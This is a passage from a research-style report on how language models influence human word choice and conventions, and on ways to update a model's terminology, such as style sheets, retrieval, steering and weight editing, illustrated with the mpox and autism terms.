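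*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that post-training is one cause of the overuse, because it can amplify raters' slight preferences for some words into strong ones. Different companies' models don't all overuse the same words, though. In Juzek's comparison, the rankings of overused words correlated at 0.85 between GPT and Claude Haiku but only 0.46 between GPT and Gemini.

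### Copying in writing

People often leave a model's words unchanged. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs expressing their political opinions, with instructions to edit each one until it reflected their view. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. A clinic employee writing a leaflet has more at stake than a survey participant, but a term in a model's first draft will probably still survive in many leaflets.

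Direct use of models seems to explain much of the change in scientific writing. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an analysis of excess vocabulary implies that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts added to the medical database PubMed in 2024. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a model revised 3,000 human-written passages to improve them, and its edits broadly matched the changes in published papers since ChatGPT's release.

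Juzek also counted how often real news used the 20 words that models most overuse in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became an average of 15.1% more frequent, while words that models and people used equally often became 4.5% less frequent. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The counts don't show whether journalists pasted in models' sentences or had picked up models' vocabulary. The mix of news sites in the collection also changed from year to year.

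### Copying in speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence that people have adopted a word. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) draws on 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Half the episodes came from before 2022 and half from after. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the podcasts. For comparison, the paper also tracked 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve".

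The AI-associated words became about 23% more common on average (a weighted log ratio of 0.210). Their synonyms became about 3% more common (0.033), which was not statistically significant. Fourteen of the 20 AI-associated words rose, but only five rose significantly. "Surpass" went from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words. "Delve" rose by 47%, but this was not significant because the word is so rare in speech. "Realm" and "crucial" fell significantly.

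This is modest evidence that word use shifted, but weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the shift. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open because many of these words were already becoming more common and nobody knows what would have happened without ChatGPT. "Align" may have become more common because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. The mix of speakers also changed, with Lex Fridman's podcast supplying about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones.

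Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) go further towards separating AI's influence from existing trends in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. Their study, since extended to April 2026, covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a comparison whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An existing trend can't easily explain a gap that opens after that date.

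In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above its comparison 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). In sports podcasts, it was slightly below its comparison. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose (13 clearly) and eight fell (two clearly). The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all early enough that ChatGPT could not have affected the results, and found almost no average change.

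They then had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

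Because the experiment used random assignment, an existing trend can't explain its result, and the podcast data suggest that something similar happened in ordinary speech. Together, the two findings make it likely that chatbots influence which words people say. But the experiment lasted only one session, and no one would refuse on principle to say "mug", as some people would with "autistic people".

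The influence can also reverse. In the last six months of the podcast data, use of "delve" was 15% below its comparison level in science and technology, and 35% below in a sample covering all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. Use of "boast" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained elevated.

### From the web into the next model

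A growing share of the text available for training comes from models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. It estimates that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate was 27.5% for the least connected sites and 11.6% for the most connected, so a developer who favours well-known sites would collect less of this text.

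Models could make the newer form of a contested term less common. As a rough example, suppose models write 24% of new text about autism, 40% of human writers use the newer form, and the models always use the more common one. The newer form's share of all new text would then be 0.76 × 40%, or about 30%. If the models instead used the two forms in the same proportions as people do, the share would stay at 40%. This example is simplified, because the 24% estimate is of pages, and an edited page may keep its author's own term.

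If people ignored the model, the share would stay at about 30% as long as models wrote 24% of the text. It would keep falling in a feedback loop only if people copied the model and their own usage dropped below 40%.

Even a fixed distortion can delay a change. A model that writes the older form until the newer one makes up half of new text would not switch until about 66% of human writers used the newer form, because 0.76 × 66% is about 50%. At the growth rate of 0.2 a year used earlier, human usage reaches 66% a little over three years after it passes 50%.

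None of these studies follows a word through the full loop, from a model's output to human usage and back to a stronger preference in a later model. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 favoured "delve" much less than earlier versions had. Developers can break this loop for a word that has become embarrassing, but they are less likely to notice a gradual change in how people use an ordinary term.

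### Conventions among AI agents

Models also write for one another, and groups of AI agents can form conventions with no person involved. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), later published in *Science Advances*, groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and could see only its own last five rounds. The instructions didn't mention that the agents were part of a group, but every group settled on one letter.

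Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. In groups choosing between Q and M, for example, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 51% of the time on their first turn and 56% by their third, because they responded differently to the same history when the two letters were swapped. Each later round reinforced the preference for M. Testing one agent for bias therefore may not reveal which term a group of agents will settle on.

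Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the group's choice ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group had chosen, compared with about 25% in the human experiment described earlier. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the agents may be repeating what their training data contained about such games. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, and most correctly identified it as a coordination game and named repeating a successful choice as the best move. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) responds that the models answered as if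 they were playing a single partner. If every pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why a committed minority could overturn the result.

The reply is persuasive about how the agents reached agreement, but it doesn't make them a good model of people. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open-weight models in several social experiments and found that only the formation of conventions held up reliably. Even that depended partly on the set-up. When each agent saw the possible names in a different order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models, and became unreliable in the eighth. (Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled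 their lists.)

Group size also affects which word a population settles on. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up that simulated much larger populations, using choice probabilities taken from four models. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. A thousand copies of one model may therefore behave more like one writer with a fixed habit than like a thousand people negotiating.

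Letters also carry no stigma, and no agent has been called by one. Flint Ashery and colleagues list norms about gender and race as future work.

Two experiments that mixed people with AI agents address the question more directly. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), group members described an abstract shape over 40 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. When a third of the members were agents, the agents supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions, probably because they started with similar vocabularies and changed less than the people did. But agreement in these groups was 23% weaker than in all-human groups.

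*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* found that pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 coordinated poorly. In the last ten of 50 rounds, they identified the right shape about 70% of the time, compared with 93% for two people and 99% for two copies of GPT-5. An AI can therefore greatly influence a group's vocabulary without helping its members understand one another any better.

### The lock-in hypothesis

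*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that the feedback loop between people and models could fix a whole population's beliefs in place. In the paper's mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the result already includes that person's own belief, so they count it twice, and the error repeats with the next report.

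Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group never settles on the truth if:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both weights are slightly above 0.1. However, this result depends heavily on how the AI combines beliefs. If it averaged them, giving each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the left-hand side would equal λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

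The same paper also describes a simulation of 100 people using GPT-4.1 nano. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that could see all their opinions, and on all four topics they ended up near one extreme. This illustrates the mechanism, but copies of one model told to trust an authority will agree more easily than people would.

The real-world data come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend also turned downward at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but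 only two results were statistically significant.

The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may have used a new version for different tasks, for example. The loop also requires that the new versions learned from earlier users' messages, and the data don't show that they did.

The hypothesis fits conventions less well than beliefs, because agreement makes a convention useful but doesn't make a false belief true. Lock-in would still matter for the autism terms if it left people with a name they had rejected, which is the worry behind value lock. The WildChat study can't show whether this is happening, because it measured which ideas people wrote about, not which of two terms they chose.

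### Contested terms remain unmeasured

No study appears to have measured whether a model's default wording changes how often people use a socially contested term. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) tested a related question, whether a model's gender bias carries over into people's writing. Participants wrote career plans for fictional students with no AI, a neutral model or a gender-biased one. But that bias concerns how writers describe men and women, not which of two competing terms they use.

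Yakura and colleagues' experiment would be easy to adapt. A chatbot could use "autistic people" with half the participants and "people with autism" with the rest, and researchers could check a month later which phrase each person used without the chatbot. They would need to record participants' views beforehand, since people with a firm preference might react against the chatbot's wording. A longer study could randomly assign clinics a model that uses one phrase or the other by default, then check which phrase staff use in letters they write without its help.

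### What this means for the four answers

Until somebody runs such studies, a developer can't know whether a default will change public usage, or by how much. Each of the four answers could change it if a model gives that answer to enough people.

A model that follows an established convention can make it look more widely used among people than it is. If the model writes "people with autism" in thousands of leaflets, a later count of leaflets will find the phrase more common than if people had written them all. The developer should therefore use surveys, or text that people are known to have written, to judge whether a form is still established.

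Following the newer convention distorts the figures in the other direction. A term could become common in leaflets and job advertisements while few people say it, as "Latinx" did on university web pages, and the next model could treat this as evidence that the term had been widely adopted. The reaction against "delve" suggests that some people might also avoid a term if they came to see it as a sign of AI writing, even if they had no objection to it before.

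A model that follows users' signals still influences the convention. When it repeats each user's own form, it adds text in roughly the proportions its users already choose, but it still uses its default for every request that contains no signal. Some signals will also have come from models. For example, an employee may paste in an old leaflet as a guide to house style when the leaflet itself started as a chatbot's draft. Users who always get their own wording back also see less of the alternative, so usage could become more divided between groups even if the overall share of each form hardly changes.

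When models choose neutral wording, they use both contested forms less. If models wrote "adults on the autism spectrum" often enough, the phrase would become a third option and might even become the convention. Addressing readers as "you" promotes no rival term, but people see the newer form less often, which could slow its spread. If a model notes that usage is divided, some users will learn of a form they had never considered.

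A developer could try to cancel the effect by having the model pick a form at random for each document, in the same proportions as people use them. In the calculation above, this leaves the forms' shares unchanged, but the model's choice is no longer predictable, as a default is meant to be.

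## Can a model's conventions be updated without full retraining?

A developer whose model uses an outdated term could train a new model on newer text, but that is slow and expensive, and the new model would soon start to go out of date too. Cheaper methods can change a model's wording. Some add text to the model's input, such as a style sheet, current guidance or a written policy. Others change its internal calculations, either while it is writing or permanently.

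### A dated style sheet

A style sheet lists preferred terms and says when and where each one applies. The company that deploys the model puts the list in the system prompt, and the model reads it at the start of every conversation. To update a convention, the company edits one line, and deleting the line undoes the change. The only ongoing drawback is that the model has to process the extra text with each request.

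A model can apply only a limited number of entries at once. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured this limit by giving GPT-4o mini rules, each for replacing one word with another in meaningless text. The model got 95% of the replacements right with up to about 37 or 38 rules. When every word needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones can probably handle more. But in work by Eliav that Kutomanov summarises, five models received between 10 and 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost none of their answers followed every rule.

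The task is easier than Kutomanov's because a clinic leaflet would need only a few entries from a long style sheet, but harder because the model has to notice exceptions such as quotations.

Models also follow instructions less well as a conversation gets longer. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using style and format rules taken from real users' requests. When the user gave one rule at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user added two more rules along the way, the share that followed all the current rules fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also declined, by up to 12% with one rule and by 40% with added rules. Replacing an old rule with a new one brought compliance back to its original level, but it then fell faster.

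*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one possible explanation, which is that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. Repeating the rules helps. In an example from *Drift No More* (2025), a small Llama model broke a word limit on its second and third turns, then complied again after a reminder. Software could therefore repeat the relevant style-sheet entries just before each new draft.

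### Retrieving current guidance

With retrieval, a program keeps a large collection of entries on conventions outside the model and looks up the few that each request needs. The program identifies the terms involved, the readers' country and the date the text is about. It discards entries that don't apply and puts the rest in the prompt. Somebody has to maintain the collection, but updating or reversing a convention only requires editing one entry. The usual failure is a missed entry. If an employee asks for a notice about "the rash that's going round", the request contains no disease name to look up, so the program should also check the finished draft.

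The best evidence for retrieval comes from law. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested models on 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. They looked for two kinds of failure:

- Post-cutoff staleness means applying an old rule after the law has changed. Since January 2025, for example, German tenants have been able to object to a termination notice by email, but a model trained on earlier text may insist on a signed letter.
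- Recency bias means applying the current rule to an event that an older one governs. In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful then, but a change in August 2017 made it lawful.

A model wrote 697 questions, and legal experts kept 312 of them. The researchers compared models working from memory, models with web search, and models that retrieved text from a collection of dated statutes. The retrieval program took the date from the question and excluded every version of the law not in force on that date. It then found the relevant paragraphs either by similarity to the question or by having the model choose from the statute's table of contents.

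The table shows the share of answers with a fully correct legal conclusion, for questions about newly changed law and for the simpler questions about old law. It gives both figures where the two retrieval methods differed.

| Question and model | From memory | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law, GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| New law, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
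| Old law, GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Old law, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| Old law, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many questions had only two possible answers, so a model could often reach the right conclusion by luck. On new law, neither model gave fully correct reasoning on any question from memory, but with retrieval they did on 46 to 51% of questions. The comparison somewhat disadvantages models answering from memory, because the prompt told them to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient. Without any texts, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of 115 questions.

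With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) on questions about events before late October 2014 than on later ones. The other set-ups showed no significant difference between the two periods, so Prior and colleagues attribute the gap more to the search results than to the models. Accuracy also dropped substantially when they removed the date filter on some of the questions.

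### From dated law to undated etiquette

A German statute has only one wording in force at a time, and the date of each change is public. The autism terms have no single correct form and no date on which one replaced the other. The legal results are therefore a reasonable guide for official changes such as "mpox", but we can't infer from them how well retrieval would work for "autistic people".

Two lessons do carry over. A model given current guidance is likely to do better than one relying on what it learned in training, and a program should distinguish the date a text is written from the date it is about. These dates differ, for example, in a new summary of an old clinical trial.

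For an undated convention, the collection should hold dated evidence instead of a rule. An entry on autism could list the surveys by year, country and language, and note what the main style guides recommend. The model would still have to weigh that evidence. Ordinary web search might mislead it here as well, because recent pages about a term may come mostly from people arguing for a change.

Showing a model how a community writes works much less well than telling it the rule. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer AI agent among agents that followed a hidden rule, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". The others shared their reasoning on difficult questions only if the newcomer followed the rule. Newcomers that merely remembered earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they used a leading model.

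Agents with extra software for working out the rule did better, but they also copied other agents' optional personal habits, even when this used up a strict word limit. The rules were deliberately arbitrary, so models may do better with etiquette they already partly know. Still, a model that learned from a clinic's old leaflets could pick up one employee's quirks along with the house style.

### A written policy

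A policy gives the model principles and reasons, so it can cover terms that nobody thought to list. For example, it could tell the model to use the disease names that the WHO recommends, and to call a group what most of its members prefer in the language of the text. The model reads the policy each time it is used, so the company can change or withdraw it at once. (A developer can also train a model on a policy, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution, but changing the model's behaviour then takes more training.)

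*Editorial Alignment* (2026) describes how an encyclopedia's editors wrote a standard for AI-generated text. They did editorial work before and during a workshop so that the standard would reflect decisions they actually make. They agreed on five values and turned them into twelve rules, such as following the encyclopedia's existing style guidelines and avoiding figurative language. A policy like this mainly requires the experts' time.

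A policy typically fails because the model misjudges how to apply it. To apply "what most members prefer", the model must know the surveys, and its knowledge may be out of date, so a policy works best together with retrieval. Models also struggle to follow long, complicated instructions completely. Kutomanov describes AgentIF, a test built from the instructions of real AI agents, in which even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

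### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes a model's calculations while it writes. (It has nothing to do with steering social norms, which Strengers and colleagues proposed.) Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. To steer a model towards a behaviour, researchers run it on prompts that express the behaviour and prompts that suppress it, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction v, which they add to the activations h at one layer:

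h′ = h + αnv

Here α is the steering strength, and n adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer. The weights stay the same, so setting α to zero undoes the change. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the method usually needs less data than further training and takes little compute to run. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a clinic using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

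Steering tends to change other behaviour as well. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three open-weight models and found that steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The effect of one behaviour on another could also differ from the reverse. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. These measurements took about 128,000 generated texts per model. Ong and colleagues correctly forecast whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68 to 78% of cases, so forecasting could reduce the testing needed but not replace it.

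These behaviours were broad, such as being concise, and a direction for a single term could have fewer side effects. A direction that favours "autistic people" might still, for instance, make a leaflet sound more like activism. It could also be unreliable, since *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering works much better for some concepts and prompts than for others.

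### Editing the weights

Weight editing changes the model itself. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which finds a layer that helps the model recall a particular fact and alters that layer's weights so the model gives a different answer. Their next method, MEMIT, spreads many such changes over several layers. Each edit is faster than retraining, but the developer needs a saved copy of the original weights to undo the edits reliably.

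Researchers usually check whether the edited fact changed, whether the change holds when they rephrase the question, and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. Later work found damage that these checks miss. *KLOD* (2026) summarises studies from 2024 in which models lost earlier edits as new ones accumulated, or became worse at reasoning and answering questions. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that the editing methods ROME and MEMIT badly damaged a small Llama model's knowledge of other subjects, while the later AlphaEdit was fairly stable.

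AlphaEdit became unstable in a larger test. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to models with about 7 billion parameters. With AlphaEdit, the Qwen2.5 model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, fell from 63% to 27.5%, about what guessing would produce. Three of the five combinations of model and method collapsed in this way, although the models still gave the edited facts correctly every time.

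MEMIT did less obvious damage to the same Qwen model. The model's MMLU score fell only to 60.5%, but it became worse at distinguishing reliable documents from unreliable ones, even for facts that nobody had edited. When a search returned a correct document along with outdated and misleading ones, editing reduced the model's accuracy from 59% to 45%. A developer who edited the weights to correct some terms could therefore make the model worse at using retrieved guidance.

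*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to repeated edits disrupting a few dominant directions in the weights that general abilities depend on. Protecting those directions preserved much of the models' ability through as many as 20,000 edits.

All these experiments edited facts, and conventions are less suited to editing. A factual question usually has one current answer, whereas "mpox" is right in a new leaflet but wrong when citing a 2019 paper with "monkeypox" in its title. An edit that makes "mpox" more likely everywhere would make the model more likely to misquote that title.

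### Added modules and time vectors

A developer can also leave the original weights alone and train a small module alongside them. Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, which does this for law. It adds a module when the statistics of incoming legal text shift, and it answers each question with the modules that best fit the question's period and subject. Older modules remain available for older cases. The system can learn about a change only after it receives text reflecting that change, so it would be slow to pick up a new disease name.

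Time vectors apply a similar idea to periods of time. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) trained a model further on text from a single year, then subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get that year's time vector. Adding the vector to the original model makes its language more like that year's, and removing it restores the original. Each training run needed only one graphics processor, though the models were small by current standards.

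Vectors for two years can be mixed to approximate a year between them:

θ = θ₀ + ατ₁ + (1 − α)τ₂

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, τ₁ and τ₂ are the two time vectors, and α sets the mix. In a test of classifying tweets by political affiliation, models trained on the first and last years scored about 0.69 and 0.70, respectively, on the years in between. An equal mix of the two time vectors scored 0.78, and a model trained on the year being tested scored 0.83. Blending all the years into one model for every period worked less well. A later paper, *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), mixes time vectors in models that search for documents.

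A time vector is poorly suited to correcting one term, because it also brings in the year's news, slang and other disputes. If writers were divided over a term that year, the model will learn the division. Modules can do hidden damage too. When Anand also made the 1,000 edits with a carefully tuned module, leaving the original weights fixed, the Qwen model's MMLU score didn't change, but its accuracy with conflicting documents fell from 59% to 47%.

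### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | How to undo it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated style sheet | A little extra text per request | Delete the entry | The model overlooks entries in long lists or conversations |
| Retrieval | Maintaining and searching a collection | Change or delete the entry | The search misses an entry or finds one for the wrong date |
| Written policy | Experts' time and a longer prompt | Restore the previous version | The model misjudges how a principle applies |
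| Activation steering | Cheap to run, but expensive to test | Stop adding the direction | Other behaviour changes |
| Weight editing | Quick edits, but extensive testing | Restore the saved weights | Hidden damage builds up over many edits |
| Added module or time vector | A short training run | Remove the module or vector | It changes much more than the intended term |

For most conventions, changing what the model reads is better than changing the model itself. A clinic can inspect a style sheet, correct it the same day, and add exceptions to individual entries. A short sheet is enough for the few terms an organisation uses constantly, while retrieval suits large sets of names, such as Vietnam's new communes and wards. A developer might still change the model to improve its default for users who supply no guidance, but should do so rarely and test each change thoroughly.

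### A style-sheet entry for mpox

The change from "monkeypox" to "mpox" is a good example because it has an official date and still needs exceptions. An entry written in December 2026 could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Preferred form | "mpox", or "mpox (monkeypox)" at first mention if readers may know only the older name |
| Start date | 28 November 2022, with both names acceptable for one year; "mpox" preferred from 28 November 2023 |
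| Scope | The disease, in new English text; does not cover the virus |
| Exceptions | Keep the original wording in quotations, titles, historical records, web addresses, and official names of products and diagnosis codes |
| What overrides it | The user's explicit request, the organisation's house style, or a US federal agency's own usage |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the WHO or a US health agency changes its usage |

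The review date matters because the next change may come without an announcement. The US government gave no public notice when it returned to "monkeypox", and the earliest example Michigan Public reports is a State Department email of 28 August 2025. A year later, *Monkeypox Virus Surveillance* used "monkeypox" for the disease in its opening sentence, so the CDC has returned to the older name in the report's text as well as its title.

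The exception for US agencies should not extend to all American readers. *Mpox after the emergency* (Sanicas, 2026) uses the newer name, and the article appears on the website of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, a professional body.

The entry applies only to English because translations have to be decided separately. PAHO says that other languages can also use "mpox", but that the WHO usually discusses translations with governments and scientific societies.

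### What blind replacement would break

A program that replaced every "monkeypox" with "mpox" would introduce errors into text that had been correct:

- The species name *Orthopoxvirus monkeypox* would become *Orthopoxvirus mpox*, which doesn't exist. Find-A-Code's *XN1BH Orthopoxvirus monkeypox Clade II* notes that the committee responsible for naming viruses adopted the current name in 2024, after the disease had changed its name.
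- Links to the CDC's pages, whose addresses contain "monkeypox", could stop working.
- The US diagnosis code B04 would get the wrong title. Vero, which publishes a guide to the codes, lists it as "Monkeypox" in the release that took effect in October 2026, with "Mpox" as an accepted term. Canada's version has been "Mpox [monkeypox]" since April 2025, according to CIHI's *ICD-10-CA code title change for mpox (monkeypox)*, and would become "Mpox [mpox]".
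- A history of the vaccine Jynneos would contain an anachronism. Agnihothram and Weina (2024), in *Review Memorandum*, use "Smallpox and Mpox Vaccine" for the current product but "Smallpox and Monkeypox Vaccine" when they describe its authorisation in August 2022, three months before the WHO announced the new name.

Replacing an old term can also reverse the meaning of a quotation. Boghuma Titanji, a Black physician who studies mpox, told NPR that "the name monkeypox was co-opted to direct vitriol toward me". Changing "monkeypox" to "mpox" in that sentence would make her blame the new name instead of the one people used against her.

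### Testing an update

A test should start with new cases that resemble real requests. For mpox, these could include a school letter, a travel notice and a clinic leaflet, some of which describe the disease without naming it. Each should be worded in several ways. Kutomanov cites work in which Dong and colleagues counted a task as passed only if the model handled every variant. Even the most robust model, GPT-5, scored 18.3% lower than on the usual test.

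The next group is cases that must not change, such as quotations, old titles and the name of the virus. These need as many examples as the new cases. If a model makes no errors on 20 quotations, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that error rate would get all 20 right about 5% of the time. If it makes no errors on 300, its true error rate could be as high as 1% by the same standard. The quotations have to differ substantially, since testing 300 versions of one sentence adds little to testing one.

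Tests of related terms show whether an update has affected language it shouldn't. An update that replaces "monkeypox" with "mpox" should not change "smallpox", "cowpox" or ordinary references to monkeys. An update that favours "autistic people" should not make the model write "epileptic people", because "people with epilepsy" is still more common.

In long conversations, testers should check the model's wording at the first, tenth and fiftieth turns, and again after the user adds other instructions. They should count the terms in the drafts rather than ask the model what the rule is. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) examines models that can repeat a rule when asked but still break it.

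A program can count terms more reliably than another model can. Kutomanov describes work by Harada and colleagues in which models received ten instructions at once. A judge model rated about 66% of answers as following all ten, but a check by a program showed that only 21% did. People will still need to check whether the model handled the exceptions sensibly.

Even an entry that covers only English needs separate tests in other languages, in case the change spreads to them. Kutomanov also cites a test in eight languages in which models made more errors in Hindi, Russian and Chinese. German text raises a further problem because official pages may use both names. The government health page *ICD-Code B04* has "Monkeypox" in its heading, which is the code's title, and "mpox" in the explanation below.

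If a developer has changed the activations or weights, or added a module, the tests should also cover the model's general ability and how it uses conflicting documents. Anand's collapsed models would have passed a test that checked only the edited facts.

### Why a fixed test set ages

Tests can go out of date, just as models can. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in tests of whether models recognise hate speech. The word "gammon", for example, used to mean only a kind of ham but became a political insult in Britain. A test written before that change can't show whether a model recognises the insult.

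Researchers tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Scores changed from year to year, and most models became worse at identifying hateful posts. The score of GPT-4o, the best model overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that drop is probably due to a change in the sample, because scores for detecting hateful posts tend to fall when such posts become rarer. Hateful posts did seem to become rarer, since one model that never correctly identified one still improved from 0.67 to 0.83 on harmless posts.

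A second experiment avoided this problem by comparing 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used a recently coined word or an older equivalent. The choice of word should not have affected whether a sentence was hateful, but six of the 20 models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10% of pairs.

The researchers then compared how four established, fixed tests and the two new experiments ranked the models. Correlations between the fixed tests and the experiments ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, compared with an average of 0.36 among the fixed tests themselves. With only 20 models, none of the correlations between the fixed tests and the experiments clearly differed from zero. The data therefore give no reason to rely on fixed-test scores to judge how well a model handles changing language, though they also don't show that models with high scores handle it worse.

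A test of conventions would become outdated in the same way. One written in early 2024 would probably have marked "monkeypox" as wrong in a new CDC document, but by August 2026 the CDC was using that term. Each test case should therefore have its own date, country and review date. Testers can keep expired cases to check whether a model still knows how people used to write.

### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

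A clinic or publisher should decide its own house style, because it knows its readers and answers to them. The developer has to decide the default for everyone else. It can follow the responsible body on official changes. When the name for a group is contested, the developer should consult members of that group who disagree with one another, and people who write for the public. A panel could recommend the wording, with a named person at the company responsible for accepting or rejecting it.

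The WHO's decision on mpox is a useful model. PAHO says the WHO consulted experts, countries and the public, who could suggest names. The advisory committees included government representatives from 45 countries. The WHO also published the factors it considered, including how widely people already used a name, how easy it was to pronounce, and whether researchers could still find older records. By contrast, when NPR asked the US health department why it had returned to the older name, the department replied only that monkeypox is the name of the disease caused by the monkeypox virus.

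A developer should publish a record of each update to a contested default, including the exact wording of the old and new entries, who made the decision and when, the evidence they used, and the main objections. CIHI's notice about the Canadian code is a good example of clear scope, because it gives the date of the new title and states that the classification of the disease stays the same.

The record should also identify the model version and include the test prompts, the results before and after the update, and the cases that failed. Outsiders could then run the same prompts and compare. The developer should keep some prompts private and let an independent tester use them, so that nobody can train a model to pass the test. Outsiders can't read a change to a model's weights as they could read a change to a style sheet, so after that kind of update they would also need access to the previous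 version while the new default is under review.
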